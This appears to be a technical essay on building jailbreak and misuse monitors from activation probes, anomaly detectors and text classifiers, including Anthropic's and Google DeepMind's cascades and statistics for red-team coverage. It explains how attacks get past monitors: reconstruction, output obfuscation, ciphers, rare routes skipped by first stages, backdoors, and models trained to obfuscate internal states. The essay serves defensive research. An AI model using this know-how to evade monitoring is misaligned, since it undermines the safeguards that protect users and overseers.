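| Known jailbreaks | 11.28% | 2.41% | 0.3% | 2.41% |
| Narrative attacks | 27.61% | 42.46% | 11.7% | 27.61% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 32.05% | 26.25% | 8.4% | 26.25% |

The lowest possible joint miss rate is zero in every row. These figures are calculated because Kramár and colleagues did not test this ensemble or publish joint errors. Of the 431 narrative attacks in their test set, AlphaEvolve missed 119 and the selected probe missed 183. The number that both missed could be anything from 0 to 119, and would be about 51 if the misses were independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between the misses, it would be about 98 (23 percent of the attacks), close to the upper limit. Considerable overlap seems likely, since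 the two probes were trained on the same short data and read activations from the same model.

On ordinary harmless prompts, the selected probe has a false-positive rate of 0.7 percent and AlphaEvolve has a rate of 0.1 percent, so the combined rate would be between 0.7 and 0.8 percent. Adding AlphaEvolve would therefore raise the false-positive rate on these prompts by at most 0.1 percentage points and lower the miss rate on narrative attacks by at least 14.85 points, however much the errors overlap. False positives could increase more on texts about security. On short hard negatives, the combined rate would be between 6.71 and 12.08 percent, compared with 6.71 percent for the selected probe alone.

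The case for adding the selected probe to AlphaEvolve is weaker. The added probe might not catch any additional narrative attacks, and it would raise false positives on ordinary prompts from 0.1 to at least 0.7 percent. AlphaEvolve might also catch more attacks on its own if the developer loosened its threshold to allow as many false positives as the ensemble. To find out which is better, the developer must run both probes on the same prompts and compare the ensemble with each probe at an equal false-positive rate.

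### Why separately built detectors fail together

Software engineers faced the same question in the 1980s. In multi-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities.

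Each student worked alone on a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and every program succeeded on more than 99 percent of cases.

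At least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if failures had been independent at the measured rates. Eight programs failed together on two cases. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them, though independent failures would probably not have overlapped at all.

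Knight and Leveson traced some joint failures to similar mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One explanation the researchers offer is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

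Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one program and did not claim that multi-version programming never works. Some proponents of multi-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

Probes have even more in common than the students' programs did, because they often share training examples and labelling mistakes and usually read the same model. A request that is well disguised as a story may be hard for all of them to detect. A rule that flags whenever any probe does still tolerates misses better than a majority vote, because an attack gets through only if every probe misses it.

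Correlation also limits what averaging can achieve. If n detectors make errors with the same variance σ² and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If the detectors' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten detectors lowers the variance by only 18 percent, and adding more can't lower it by more than 20 percent. In the bell-curve example, a single detector misses 18 percent of harmful texts at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. Averaging two such detectors cuts this to 0.5 percent if their errors are independent, but only to 13 percent if the correlation is 0.8. Several of Natarajan and colleagues' deception probes had scores that correlated at 0.84 or more, so averaging them would probably have helped little.

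Very low joint miss rates are also hard to verify. If ten probes each missed 10 percent of attacks independently, all ten would miss only one attack in ten billion, and no test set is large enough to confirm that. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to multi-version programming in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the claimed failure rates are extremely low.

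### Different random seeds

A developer who wants less correlated errors has to make the detectors differ in some way. The easiest thing to vary is the random seed, which sets a probe's starting weights. Kramár and colleagues chose the best of 100 versions of each design, but this was not an ensemble because only one probe would run in the final monitor.

Choosing a seed reduced the combined error on test data by 0.008 on average across designs, with a median of 0.003, but raised the linear moving average's error from 0.084 to 0.086. Kramár and colleagues calculate that switching from the linear mean probe to the best design gave over 13 times the median improvement from choosing a seed.

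Averaging versions of a probe trained from different random seeds, instead of choosing one, would do little for a simple linear probe, because training leads to almost the same weights from any starting point. The linear mean probe had a median error of 0.064 across seeds, and even its best seed on the test data only reached 0.061. Designs whose results depend more on the seed, such as MultiMax, might benefit, because averaging would make the result less dependent on picking a good version. But the versions would still share the same training data and design, so they could easily miss the same attacks.

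### Different layers

Probes that read different layers have different inputs, and a harm signal may be clearer at one depth than at another. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector and trained a linear probe on it. The score is then

score = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + b

with one activation and one set of weights for each layer. This is equivalent to a sum of linear probes, one per layer, except that training sets all their weights together. As mentioned earlier, versions that read fewer layers let through more attacks. The all-layer probe has many weights to learn, but training on more than about a quarter of the available exchanges brought no further improvement.

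A probe trained on several layers together can subtract one layer's signal from another's, which an average of separately trained probes can't do. Suppose layer 10 responds to both harm and the topic of chemistry, while layer 20 responds only to chemistry. Layer 20 alone can't detect harm, but subtracting its signal from layer 10's leaves the part due to harm.

Two studies from 2026 combine layers in other ways. *LLM Safety From Within*, by Jiao, Liu and colleagues, uses linear probes to find safety-related neurons throughout a model, then combines them with adaptive weights for each layer. *Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, tests probes that detect statements a model believes to be false. It compares averages of single-layer probes with designs that read several layers together. The training set contained 163,016 conversations from 28 sources.

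The simpler ensembles had one probe on each of six layers, from 30 to 90 percent of the way through the model, and averaged the scores from all layers where the probe's training loss was below 0.6. Guessing would give a loss of about 0.69 on this data, so the rule excluded only layers whose probes did little better than chance. The most flexible design was a small transformer that combined information across tokens and layers.

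Hollinsworth and colleagues report that probes detected sabotage by AI agents better when they were more flexible or had more training data. In SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which an agent may secretly pursue a second goal, their strongest probes had an AUC of 0.987. These results suggest that a plain average over layers discards useful information, at least for deception. But more flexible probes need more examples, so a developer with only a hundred examples of some type of misuse may do better with the average.

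The same team used subtraction to reduce errors that two scores share. They appended a question to the conversation, such as whether the model had answered truthfully, and ran the probe once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The final score is the difference between the two scores, so anything in the conversation that raises both equally has no effect.

### A probe and a text classifier

Cunningham and colleagues also combined detectors with different kinds of input. They had one probe and two external classifiers, which are separate language models that judge the text. The small classifier came from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the extra-small one came from a model about a third of that size. For each pair, they computed

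combined logit = α × z₁ + (1 − α) × z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are the two logits and α is a weight between 0 and 1. They tested the pairs on the same weapons-related exchanges as the probe alone, again with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent on ordinary conversations.

The probe and the small classifier formed the best pair, letting through far fewer attacks than either did alone. Pairing the two external classifiers helped only modestly, even though that pair takes more compute to run. The probe and the small classifier also had a lower rank correlation than the two external classifiers, meaning that their scores ordered the same exchanges less similarly.

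This happened even though the detectors had similar training data and the probe's training labels came from another external classifier, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. A text classifier must interpret an obscure exchange independently, while the probe reads activations from the model that is producing the answer.

The correlation is weaker evidence than the attack results, because two detectors could rank the obvious attacks differently and still miss the same difficult ones. The attack results are slightly optimistic, because the team chose α for each pair on the same data it used for testing. This probably matters little for the best pair, since equal weights were close to optimal and a developer could have used them without tuning. In the production system, the probe has a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

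The false-positive comparison covers only ordinary conversations. On harmless scientific requests, the probe raised more false alarms than the external classifiers, and an average that includes the probe's score may still produce some of them. A developer with many scientists among its users should include such requests when setting the weights and the threshold.

### Detectors trained only on harmless texts

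All of these detectors learn from examples of harm. An anomaly detector learns only what harmless activations look like and flags anything sufficiently different, so in principle it could catch a route nobody has thought of. *SafetyNet* (Chaudhary and Barez, 2025) combines four such detectors, each sensitive to a different kind of structure.

The first uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation x lies from the harmless average μ, given how the numbers normally vary together:

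distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the harmless activations, which describes how much each number varies and how closely each pair moves together. In the two-number example, suppose harmless activations average (1.5, 1.5), each number has a variance of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. The harmful requests at (3, 1) and (1, 3) both have a distance of 4.5, because one number is high while the other is low. The ordinary request at (1, 1) and the hard negative at (2, 2) have a distance of 0.5. The detector therefore separates the two harmful requests from the two harmless ones without having seen a harmful example.

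The other three detectors compress an activation, reconstruct it, and flag it as anomalous if the reconstruction error is large. Principal component analysis does this with a small number of directions. An autoencoder uses a neural network, so it can also learn curved patterns. A variational autoencoder adds a model of how the compressed values are distributed.

Chaudhary and Barez tested the detectors on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B models with a backdoor, which is hidden training that makes a model produce harmful text when a trigger phrase appears. They examined the models' attention patterns as well as their activations. When they also trained the models to make harmful internal states look harmless, some detectors became less effective, but others could still detect the signal because it had changed form, for example from non-linear patterns to linear ones. This supports combining detectors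 of different kinds. Craighero (2023) had earlier taken a similar approach, combining three kinds of detector to find manipulated images.

More monitors of the same kind may add much less protection. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) found that models trained to evade one vulnerable monitor could also evade similar monitors not used in training.

Chaudhary and Barez report 96 percent accuracy in detecting harmful cases. This is the share of harmful cases the ensemble caught, so it is closer to recall than to overall accuracy, and it doesn't show how many harmless texts the ensemble would flag in ordinary use. A backdoor trigger is also an unusually distinct cause of harmful output, whereas a plain request for malware may produce activations much closer to those from an ordinary programming request.

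False alarms are the main problem with anomaly detectors, because most unusual texts are harmless. In the two-number example, a harmless text in a rare language might have the activation (0, −2). Probes A and B would both pass it, but its Mahalanobis distance is 5.2, larger than either harmful request's. If an anomaly detector could block texts on its own, it might use up most of the false-positive budget. A developer could instead have people review a sample of its flags, then train an ordinary probe on any new kinds of misuse they find.

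## What probes cost and what a text classifier adds

A text classifier can catch attacks that a probe misses, but running one on every conversation takes a lot of compute. A cascade reduces this by screening every conversation with a detector that uses little compute and escalating only some cases to one that uses more.

### Operations per token

A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads, so a probe that reads L layers with d numbers each needs about 2 × L × d operations per token. A language model with N parameters needs about 2 × N operations per token, excluding the attention operations that increase with the length of the text.

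Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difference with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They assume that the 27-billion-parameter version has 46 layers and a width of 4,096, so running a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token in total. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a small external classifier would take about 8 billion operations per token.

The layer count and width appear to be wrong. Ji (2025), in *Gemma explained*, a post on Google's developer blog, prints the structure of the 27-billion-parameter model, which has 62 layers and a width of 5,376. The probe would then need

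2 × 62 × 5,376 ≈ 667,000

operations per token. This is nearly twice the published figure but still only about one 12,000th of the small classifier's cost. A hundred such probes would need about 67 million operations per token, or 0.8 percent of what the classifier needs.

Probes that contain a neural network need somewhat more computation. The attention probes in the Gemini study first pass each activation through two layers of 100 units. For a probe that reads one layer of a model as wide as Gemma 3 27B, this takes about 1.1 million operations per token. A hundred of these probes would use about 1.4 percent as much computation as the small classifier, or less if they shared the two 100-unit layers.

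### Costs that grow with each probe

Computation therefore does not limit the number of probes. Labelling data takes more resources. For the Gemini probes, cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attacks and short hard negatives, and a probe for fraud or biological weapons would need different experts.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* trained probes on synthetic text to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as medical advice. Adding only 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved the results, and the synthetic data remained useful even with 256 real examples. However, half of the added examples were high-stakes, and harmful requests are much rarer in ordinary traffic. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, finding 16 harmful examples by random sampling would mean labelling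 about 16,000 conversations.

Each probe also needs harmless data to set its threshold, and its false alarms use up part of the shared budget. Its weights apply to one model's activations, so the developer has to retrain and recalibrate every probe when switching to a new model. Anthropic, for example, did its probe research on Claude Sonnet 4 but needed a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to guard Sonnet 4.5. An external classifier reads only text, so the developer can keep it, though it still needs testing on the new model's responses.

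The probes can share most of the computation for retraining, because running the model once over the training data produces activations for all of them. Storing those activations may be impractical. At two bytes per number, the layers of Gemma 3 27B together produce about 0.67 megabytes per token, or 13 gigabytes for an exchange of 20,000 tokens. Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to recompute activations during training than to load them from storage, and they could train several versions of a probe at once on the same activations. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing activations, but their probes read a single layer, whose activations would take up about 0.2 gigabytes for the same exchange.

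More components also mean more software that can fail. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the systems around their classifiers could work as jailbreaks, so they recommend testing the system end to end.

### What a text classifier can see

The Gemini probes classify a prompt before the model has written anything, so they can't detect whether the model will refuse, give general information or provide working attack code. An external classifier that reads the response can detect which of these happened. A probe that reads activations during the response, as Anthropic's does, can also use this information, so part of the difference between the Gemini probes and an external classifier comes from when they run.

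A separate language model can also interpret a sentence as a whole, whereas a probe may react to individual words. The high-stakes probes raised a false alarm over a remark about taking a food delivery through an emergency exit, and jokes about serious subjects lowered their scores. Developers can also describe what they want a language model to detect in ordinary language. Kramár's team gave Gemini 2.5 Flash written instructions and did not train it for the task. A policy change may then require editing the instructions instead of labelling new examples.

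But better instructions won't necessarily improve accuracy. Kramár's team wrote eight alternative sets of instructions, and none beat the original on both missed attacks and false alarms. Most reduced one kind of error but increased the other. The cipher experiments described earlier also suggest that enciphered text can defeat a text classifier while leaving a usable signal in the activations.

### Why Anthropic moved to exchange classifiers

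Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's response. Neither classifier evaluated the prompt and response together, and attackers found two ways to exploit this.

Reconstruction attacks scatter the pieces of a harmful request through a larger text for the model to reassemble, so each piece looks harmless to the input classifier. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of a response that calls chemical reagents "food flavorings". The code is explained in the prompt, so the response alone looks like cooking advice to an output classifier.

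These disguises also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, to test two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised answers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one attack and to 32.3 percent with the other, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

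An exchange classifier addresses both weaknesses by judging the response together with the prompt. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the growing response in batches of tokens. Even if the scattered pieces look harmless, the attack often becomes recognisable when the model begins to reassemble them. Cunningham's team used its existing input classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, without special training. In tests with human attackers, the exchange classifier more than halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities per attempt, but the system cost 50 percent more to run because a larger model had to read the responses.

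### How a cascade saves computation

If a detector costing C₁ screens all traffic and escalates a share f to a detector costing C₂, the average cost is

C₁ + f × C₂

With a probe as the first stage, C₁ is close to zero and the cost depends almost entirely on f.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) compares several possible first stages for detecting prompts about biological weapons. One reuses the monitored model's computation up to its last layer and retrains only that layer as a classifier. Another appends a question about whether the conversation is harmful, then applies a probe to the final token. The table compares these with separately trained smaller models. The costs are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential.

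| Detector | Cost, as a share of the monitored model | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.1% | Worse than a separate model costing 0.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 0.1% | Between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Similar to the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Similar to a separate model costing 25% |

The researchers then used a retrained copy of the full-size model as the second stage. Screening with either the moving-average probe or the single retrained layer cut computation by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of accuracy. If 5 percent of prompts reach the second stage, the whole monitor uses 5.1 percent of the full model's computation with the probe and 9.25 percent with the retrained layer. The retrained layer generally performed better, but the probe was the best choice when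 the monitor had to use less than 5 percent of that computation.

Some of the cascades were slightly more accurate than the full-size classifier alone, evidently because the first stage screened out harmless prompts that the larger model would have flagged, while missing few harmful ones. However, the tests used a fixed set of harmful prompts. Most were altered versions of dangerous biology questions, and the rest came from people who had attacked other systems. The results therefore don't show how the cascades would perform against someone trying to get past them.

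### Constitutional Classifiers++ in production

Anthropic's first cascade for this system used the two external classifiers described earlier, without a probe. The smaller one screened all traffic and escalated about 10 percent to the one based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final system replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

If the probe's score crosses a threshold at any point in the response, the system sends the exchange to the Haiku 4.5 classifier and calculates

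final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the probe gives a harmless chemistry question a logit of +3 and the classifier gives it −4. The final logit is 1.65 − 1.8 = −0.15, so with a threshold of zero the response continues. If the classifier instead gives it −2, the final logit is +0.75 and the system blocks the response. The classifier can therefore prevent a block when the probe's logit is high, but only if it is confident enough that the question is harmless.

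In a trial on real traffic from December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic and the complete system flagged 0.05 percent. At most about one in 110 escalated exchanges would therefore have ended in a refusal. The probe can be much more sensitive than a monitor that blocks by itself, because most of its false alarms lead only to extra computation. This matters for scientists, because the probe flags their harmless requests more often than the external classifiers do.

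The table compares Anthropic's four systems, with the cost of the separate input and output classifiers set at 100.

| System | Relative compute | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two external classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and external classifier in a cascade | 3.5 | 0.050% |

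The final system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. Only part of that saving comes from the probe. Cunningham and colleagues report that, before they added a first stage, switching to the newer Haiku-based classifier and a more efficient pipeline had already reduced compute by a factor of three.

In the first cascade, the smaller classifier accounted for 21.4 of the 27.8 units of cost (about 77 percent), and the larger one for the remaining 6.4. The probe in the second cascade removes almost all of the 21.4. Reducing escalations from 10 to 5.5 percent lowers the 6.4 to about 3.5, which matches the second cascade's published total. Any further saving would have to come from escalating less traffic or using a cheaper second stage.

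Anthropic estimates that the complete system would add roughly 1 percent to the cost of serving Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7 percent for the company's original classifiers. The percentage would be higher for a cheaper model, because the second-stage classifier would cost the same to run.

The refusal rates are harder to compare because the team measured them at different times and on different models. The rise from 0.036 to 0.050 percent may therefore reflect a change in traffic. The rates also include correct refusals, so the false-positive rates should be slightly lower. Anthropic describes the final rate as an 87 percent drop, but that is from the 0.38 percent it reported for its original system. The drop from the 0.073 percent in the table is about 32 percent, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one, so the probe's clear advantage is that it uses less compute.

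### The Gemini cascade

Kramár's team used two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if it is above the upper one. Only prompts that score between the two go to a language model, which then decides alone. This saves computation on obvious attacks, but the language model can't correct a false alarm that scores above the upper threshold.

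To find the best thresholds, the team started with a system that sent every prompt to the language model. It then calculated how the error would change if the probe took over the lowest-scoring or highest-scoring prompts, and expanded the probe's share from whichever end added the least error per call saved. The error can fall at first. Suppose the 1,000 lowest-scoring prompts are all harmless, but Gemini 2.5 Flash flags three of them. Leaving these prompts to the probe avoids 1,000 calls and three false alarms. The error rises again once the probe takes over prompts that Flash judges better.

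Kramár and colleagues report that, at its best point, the cascade sent about 8 percent of cases to Flash and had a lower combined error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and overlap, so the evidence for better accuracy is weak. The team also picked the best point from the test results, which slightly favours the cascade. They calculated the error bars as if the deferred prompts were no harder than the rest, although the cascade defers prompts because the probe is uncertain about them.

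The published cost, one-fiftieth that of sending every prompt to Flash, is lower than the reported deferral rates would produce if all prompts were equally long. Sending 8 percent of them to Flash would then cost about one-twelfth as much as sending them all. An appendix to the study gives the deferred share at the same operating point as about 3 percent, which would cost about one thirty-third as much. The published figure could still be correct if the deferred prompts were shorter than average, which is possible because some prompts in the test set contain nearly a million tokens.

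As a second stage, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave better results than the larger, more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost. Pro raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks of every kind in the study, including 33.87 percent of narrative attacks, compared with 20.65 percent for Flash. Developers should therefore test a possible second stage on the traffic it will receive instead of assuming the largest model is best.

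### Choosing which cases to escalate

Anthropic's system escalates text with high scores, and Google DeepMind's escalates text with intermediate ones. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* instead ranks all texts by probe score and sends those closest to the median to a language model. The final score for these texts is the average of the probe's score and the language model's. Combining the two detectors this way worked better than using either alone across a range of amounts of compute, even when the language model was weaker than the probe.

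The probe in this study was accurate enough to be a first stage but not to block users by itself. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it caught 43 percent of high-stakes cases, compared with 55 percent for the best language model. It caught many more at false-positive rates of 20 to 40 percent, which might be acceptable for a first stage if the second stage used little enough compute.

Escalating texts near the median makes sense only because half of the texts in these tests were high-stakes, which puts the median roughly where the two classes meet. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the median conversation is harmless, and almost all the harmful ones should be near the top of the ranking. Escalating the middle 10 percent would use the entire budget on conversations that don't need a second look. A developer applying this design to misuse should therefore centre the escalated range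 on the decision threshold.

A first stage can also detect a conversation's topic instead of harm. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5, which starts with a fast classifier that determines whether a conversation is about biology. A topic classifier may still work when an unfamiliar attack style hides the intent. However, it also escalates harmless biology questions, and an attack that disguises the topic can get past it.

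### Attacks that never reach the second stage

A cascade can't catch an attack that its first stage lets through, however good the second stage is. Suppose 90 percent of attacks follow a common route and 10 percent follow a rare one. The first stage escalates 98 percent of the common attacks and 60 percent of the rare ones, so its average recall is

0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 60 = 94.2 percent

The table follows 1,000 attacks through this cascade, with a second stage that catches 95 percent of whatever reaches it.

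| | Common route | Rare route | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Escalated | 882 | 60 | 942 |
| Caught | 838 | 57 | 895 |
| Overall recall | 93.1% | 57.0% | 89.5% |

The rare route accounts for a tenth of attacks but 40 of the 58 that the first stage misses. Even a perfect second stage would raise recall on the rare route only to 60 percent. If attackers learned about this weakness and all switched to the rare route, the cascade's recall would fall from 89.5 to 57 percent.

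Developers can easily overlook rare attack styles when setting the first-stage threshold. For the cascade with two external classifiers, Cunningham's team set this threshold so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of examples from internal attack data. A detector can meet that target and still miss most attacks of a rare style. The combined error for the Gemini cascade can likewise be low even if the cascade misses most of them. Flash missed about half as many narrative attacks as the selected probe, but it can only catch one if the probe's score is high enough to send it on.

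One remedy is to lower the first-stage threshold. If Anthropic's probe escalated 11 percent of traffic instead of 5.5 percent, relative compute would rise from 3.5 to about 7, still a quarter of what the cascade used without a probe. A lower threshold helps only if the rare attacks score higher than most harmless traffic. If the probe doesn't respond to them at all, the developer would have to escalate almost everything.

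The other remedy is a second probe, trained on the rare route. Suppose it escalates another 1 percent of traffic and detects 28 of the 40 rare attacks that the first probe missed. First-stage recall on the rare route then rises from 60 to 88 percent, and the relative cost rises from 3.5 to about 4.1. The new probe's false alarms go to the text classifier, so most of them need not lead to refusals. Adding route-specific probes is therefore much easier in a cascade than in a system that blocks every text flagged by any probe.

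The final score has to take the new probe into account. Suppose the original probe gives a rare attack a logit of −4, the new probe gives it +2 and the text classifier gives it +3. Anthropic's formula with the original probe's logit gives 0.55 × (−4) + 0.45 × 3 = −0.85. With a threshold of zero, the attack is not blocked, even though the text classifier scored it as harmful. Using the logit of the probe that escalated the exchange gives +2.45 instead. A developer who makes this change needs to recalibrate the final threshold on harmless traffic.

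Researchers disagree about how easily an attacker could get past a probe. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes may be less robust to direct attacks than separate classifiers, partly because they are part of the model under attack. Anthropic's later red-teaming of the production cascade is encouraging, but Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the monitor.

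A developer won't find such attacks in escalated traffic, which contains only what the first stage flagged, but can look for them by sending a small random sample of low-scoring conversations to the text classifier. Random escalation is less useful as a defence, since an attacker can repeat a request until it isn't selected. Kramár and colleagues raise this concern about randomised cascades and prefer fixed thresholds.

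## Estimating how much of the range of routes is covered

A test can measure recall only on attacks already collected. Attackers may use other routes, and a monitor that misses those attacks leaves no record of them. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught, and software testers have borrowed some of their methods. These methods can give a developer a rough idea of how much is missing, but red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses, violates several of their assumptions.

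### Three measures of coverage

Coverage is how much of the range of routes a set of detectors catches at a stated false-positive rate. A developer can report recall on each known route, or one figure for all known routes, weighted by how often attackers use them. Both leave out attacks on routes missing from the developer's catalogue, so the share of attacks that use such routes is a third quantity to estimate. The three combine as

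overall recall = (1 − u) × Σ w(i) × r(i) + u × r(new)

where u is the share of attacks on uncatalogued routes, w(i) is route i's share of the remaining attacks, r(i) is recall on that route, and r(new) is recall on uncatalogued routes. Held-out-route tests give a rough value for r(new).

The invented figures below show recall for three probes with a combined false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

| Route | Share of known attacks | Plain-request probe | Story probe | Long-document probe | At least one probe |
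|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 60% | 95% | 40% | 70% | 97% |
| Story | 20% | 30% | 85% | 20% | 88% |
| Gradual conversation | 12% | 35% | 40% | 30% | 55% |
| Long document | 6% | 10% | 5% | 92% | 93% |
| Cipher | 2% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown |

The three probes together missed nearly half of the gradual conversations they were tested on. Recall on ciphers is unknown, and a developer should record it that way rather than enter zero or omit the row. If the long-document probe failed, the other two would miss nearly all harmful output reached through long documents.

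By weighted recall, the probes catch 88 percent of known attacks through the four tested routes. Catching cipher attacks could add at most 2 percentage points. If 5 percent of all attacks used uncatalogued routes and the probes caught 40 percent of those, overall recall would be 0.95 × 88 + 0.05 × 40 = 85.6 percent.

The choice of weights can greatly change the coverage estimate. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) sorted attacks from 932 research papers into a grid of 24 cells, with four targets (such as hijacking a tool) and six techniques (such as persuasion). Six public benchmarks covered at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 25 percent. Weighting each cell by the number of attack types in it raised coverage to about 80 percent, because the benchmarks test the most heavily studied cells.

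A cell in such a grid can also be empty even though attacks of that kind exist. For example, Iyer and colleagues list no attack types that steal information through instructions hidden in external data, but two of the benchmarks test that combination.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "coverage" more narrowly, to mean how many of six threat categories an automated attacker activates. An attacker could get the maximum score with one success in each category.

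Realistic weights are hard to find. Counts of research papers reflect what researchers study, and no large collection of real attack traffic seems to be public. *SCARCE* (2026), which estimates how often jailbreaks occur across a whole service, treats the share of hostile traffic as an adjustable number. It started from a public benchmark with about 200 harmful behaviours, expanded it to about 2,000, and still found the data too limited to model real users. A developer can therefore report recall under several sets of weights, including one that puts all the weight on the worst route.

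Past frequency may also understate a route's importance. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks scores how many kinds of attack a technique works on and, separately, how easily an attacker could obtain it. A broad, newly published technique may soon become common even if it rarely appears in past logs.

### A test with no misses

Suppose a probe catches all 300 attacks in a test of one route. If its true miss rate is p and the attacks are independent, the chance of no misses is (1 − p)^300. This chance is 5 percent when p is about 1 percent, so the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the miss rate is about 1 percent. For n attacks with no misses, the bound is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. The earlier limits on false-positive rates follow from the same rule.

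Attacks built from the same templates aren't independent, however. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results for the same template. If the 300 attacks came from 12 templates with 25 prompts each, a correlation of only 0.1 would reduce them to the equivalent of 88. The upper bound would rise from 1 to about 3.4 percent. Kaur describes the correction as an approximation, but clustering always weakens the evidence from a clean test.

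The number of trials can be even smaller when attackers adapt. If an expert sends 100 prompts and adjusts each one after seeing the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial because the prompts depend on one another. If three such campaigns fail, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance that a similar campaign would succeed is 63 percent. Treating the 300 prompts as separate trials would give a bound of 1 percent.

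How much a failed campaign reveals also depends on the attacker's skill. Suppose a campaign would succeed 90 percent of the time against a weak monitor and 10 percent of the time against a strong one. A failure is then nine times as likely with the strong monitor. If the success rates were 90 and 85 percent, a failure would be only 1.5 times as likely. Kaur recommends measuring the success rate against a weak monitor on a system with a known weakness. A developer could do this by switching off one probe without telling the red team and checking whether they find the gap.

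Repeated responses to one prompt create a similar problem. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts, with five responses each, and reported that four prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2 percent of prompts, but Kaur points out that it doesn't give the rate per response. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that safety training often makes harmful responses unlikely without removing them, so a prompt that gets a safe response once may get a harmful one on the tenth attempt.

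### The chance that the next attack is new

The rule of three bounds the miss rate on the kind of attack that the developer tested, and says nothing about other routes. To estimate how common those are, a developer can use the Good–Turing estimator. I. J. Good published it in 1953, drawing on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. It needs only the number of attacks n and the number of routes seen exactly once, f₁:

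u = f₁/n

If 500 attacks fall into 40 routes and 12 of the routes appear only once, the estimated chance that the next attack uses a new route is 12/500, or 2.4 percent. This is because 12 of the 500 attacks use a route that none of the other 499 use, so each of those 12 would have looked new if it had arrived last.

The uncertainty may be large. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a proof by McAllester and Ortiz that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is wrong by no more than

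1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n)

With 500 attacks and 95 percent confidence, the error is at most 23 percentage points, so the true value could be anywhere from zero to about 25 percent. The actual error will usually be smaller, because this limit has to hold for every possible mix of routes. Reducing the limit to one percentage point would take about 260,000 attacks.

A low chance of a new route doesn't mean that the catalogue is nearly complete. Suppose 8 of the 40 routes appeared exactly twice. Chao1, an estimator from ecology, puts the number of unseen routes at a minimum of about

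((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2 × f₂) = (499/500) × 144/16 ≈ 9

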